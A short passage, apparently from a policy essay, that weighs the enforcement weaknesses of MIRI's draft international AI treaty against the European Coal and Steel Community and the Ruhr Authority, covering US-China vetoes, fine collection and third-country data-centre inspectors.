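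The Community also relied on its members being friendly enough to enforce decisions against themselves. National authorities collected the fines their own firms owed. Under a similar rule, Chinese officials would have to collect fines from Huawei, and American officials from Google, on the orders of a body that included both countries. A parliamentary assembly would have similar difficulties, since delegates from a legislature controlled by China's Communist Party would be unlikely to censure an authority that the Party wanted to keep in office.

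MIRI's draft refers disputes to the Executive Council, which may act as a "neutral arbitrator". If the United States and China accused each other, the Council would consist of the two parties to the dispute, and each could veto a finding against itself. The governments that ran the Ruhr Authority avoided this problem by denying Germany a vote on its own default, which no great power would accept today. Inspectors from third countries could do part of a court's work by publishing their findings on whether a suspicious data centre had broken the limit, but the two governments would still have to decide how to respond.
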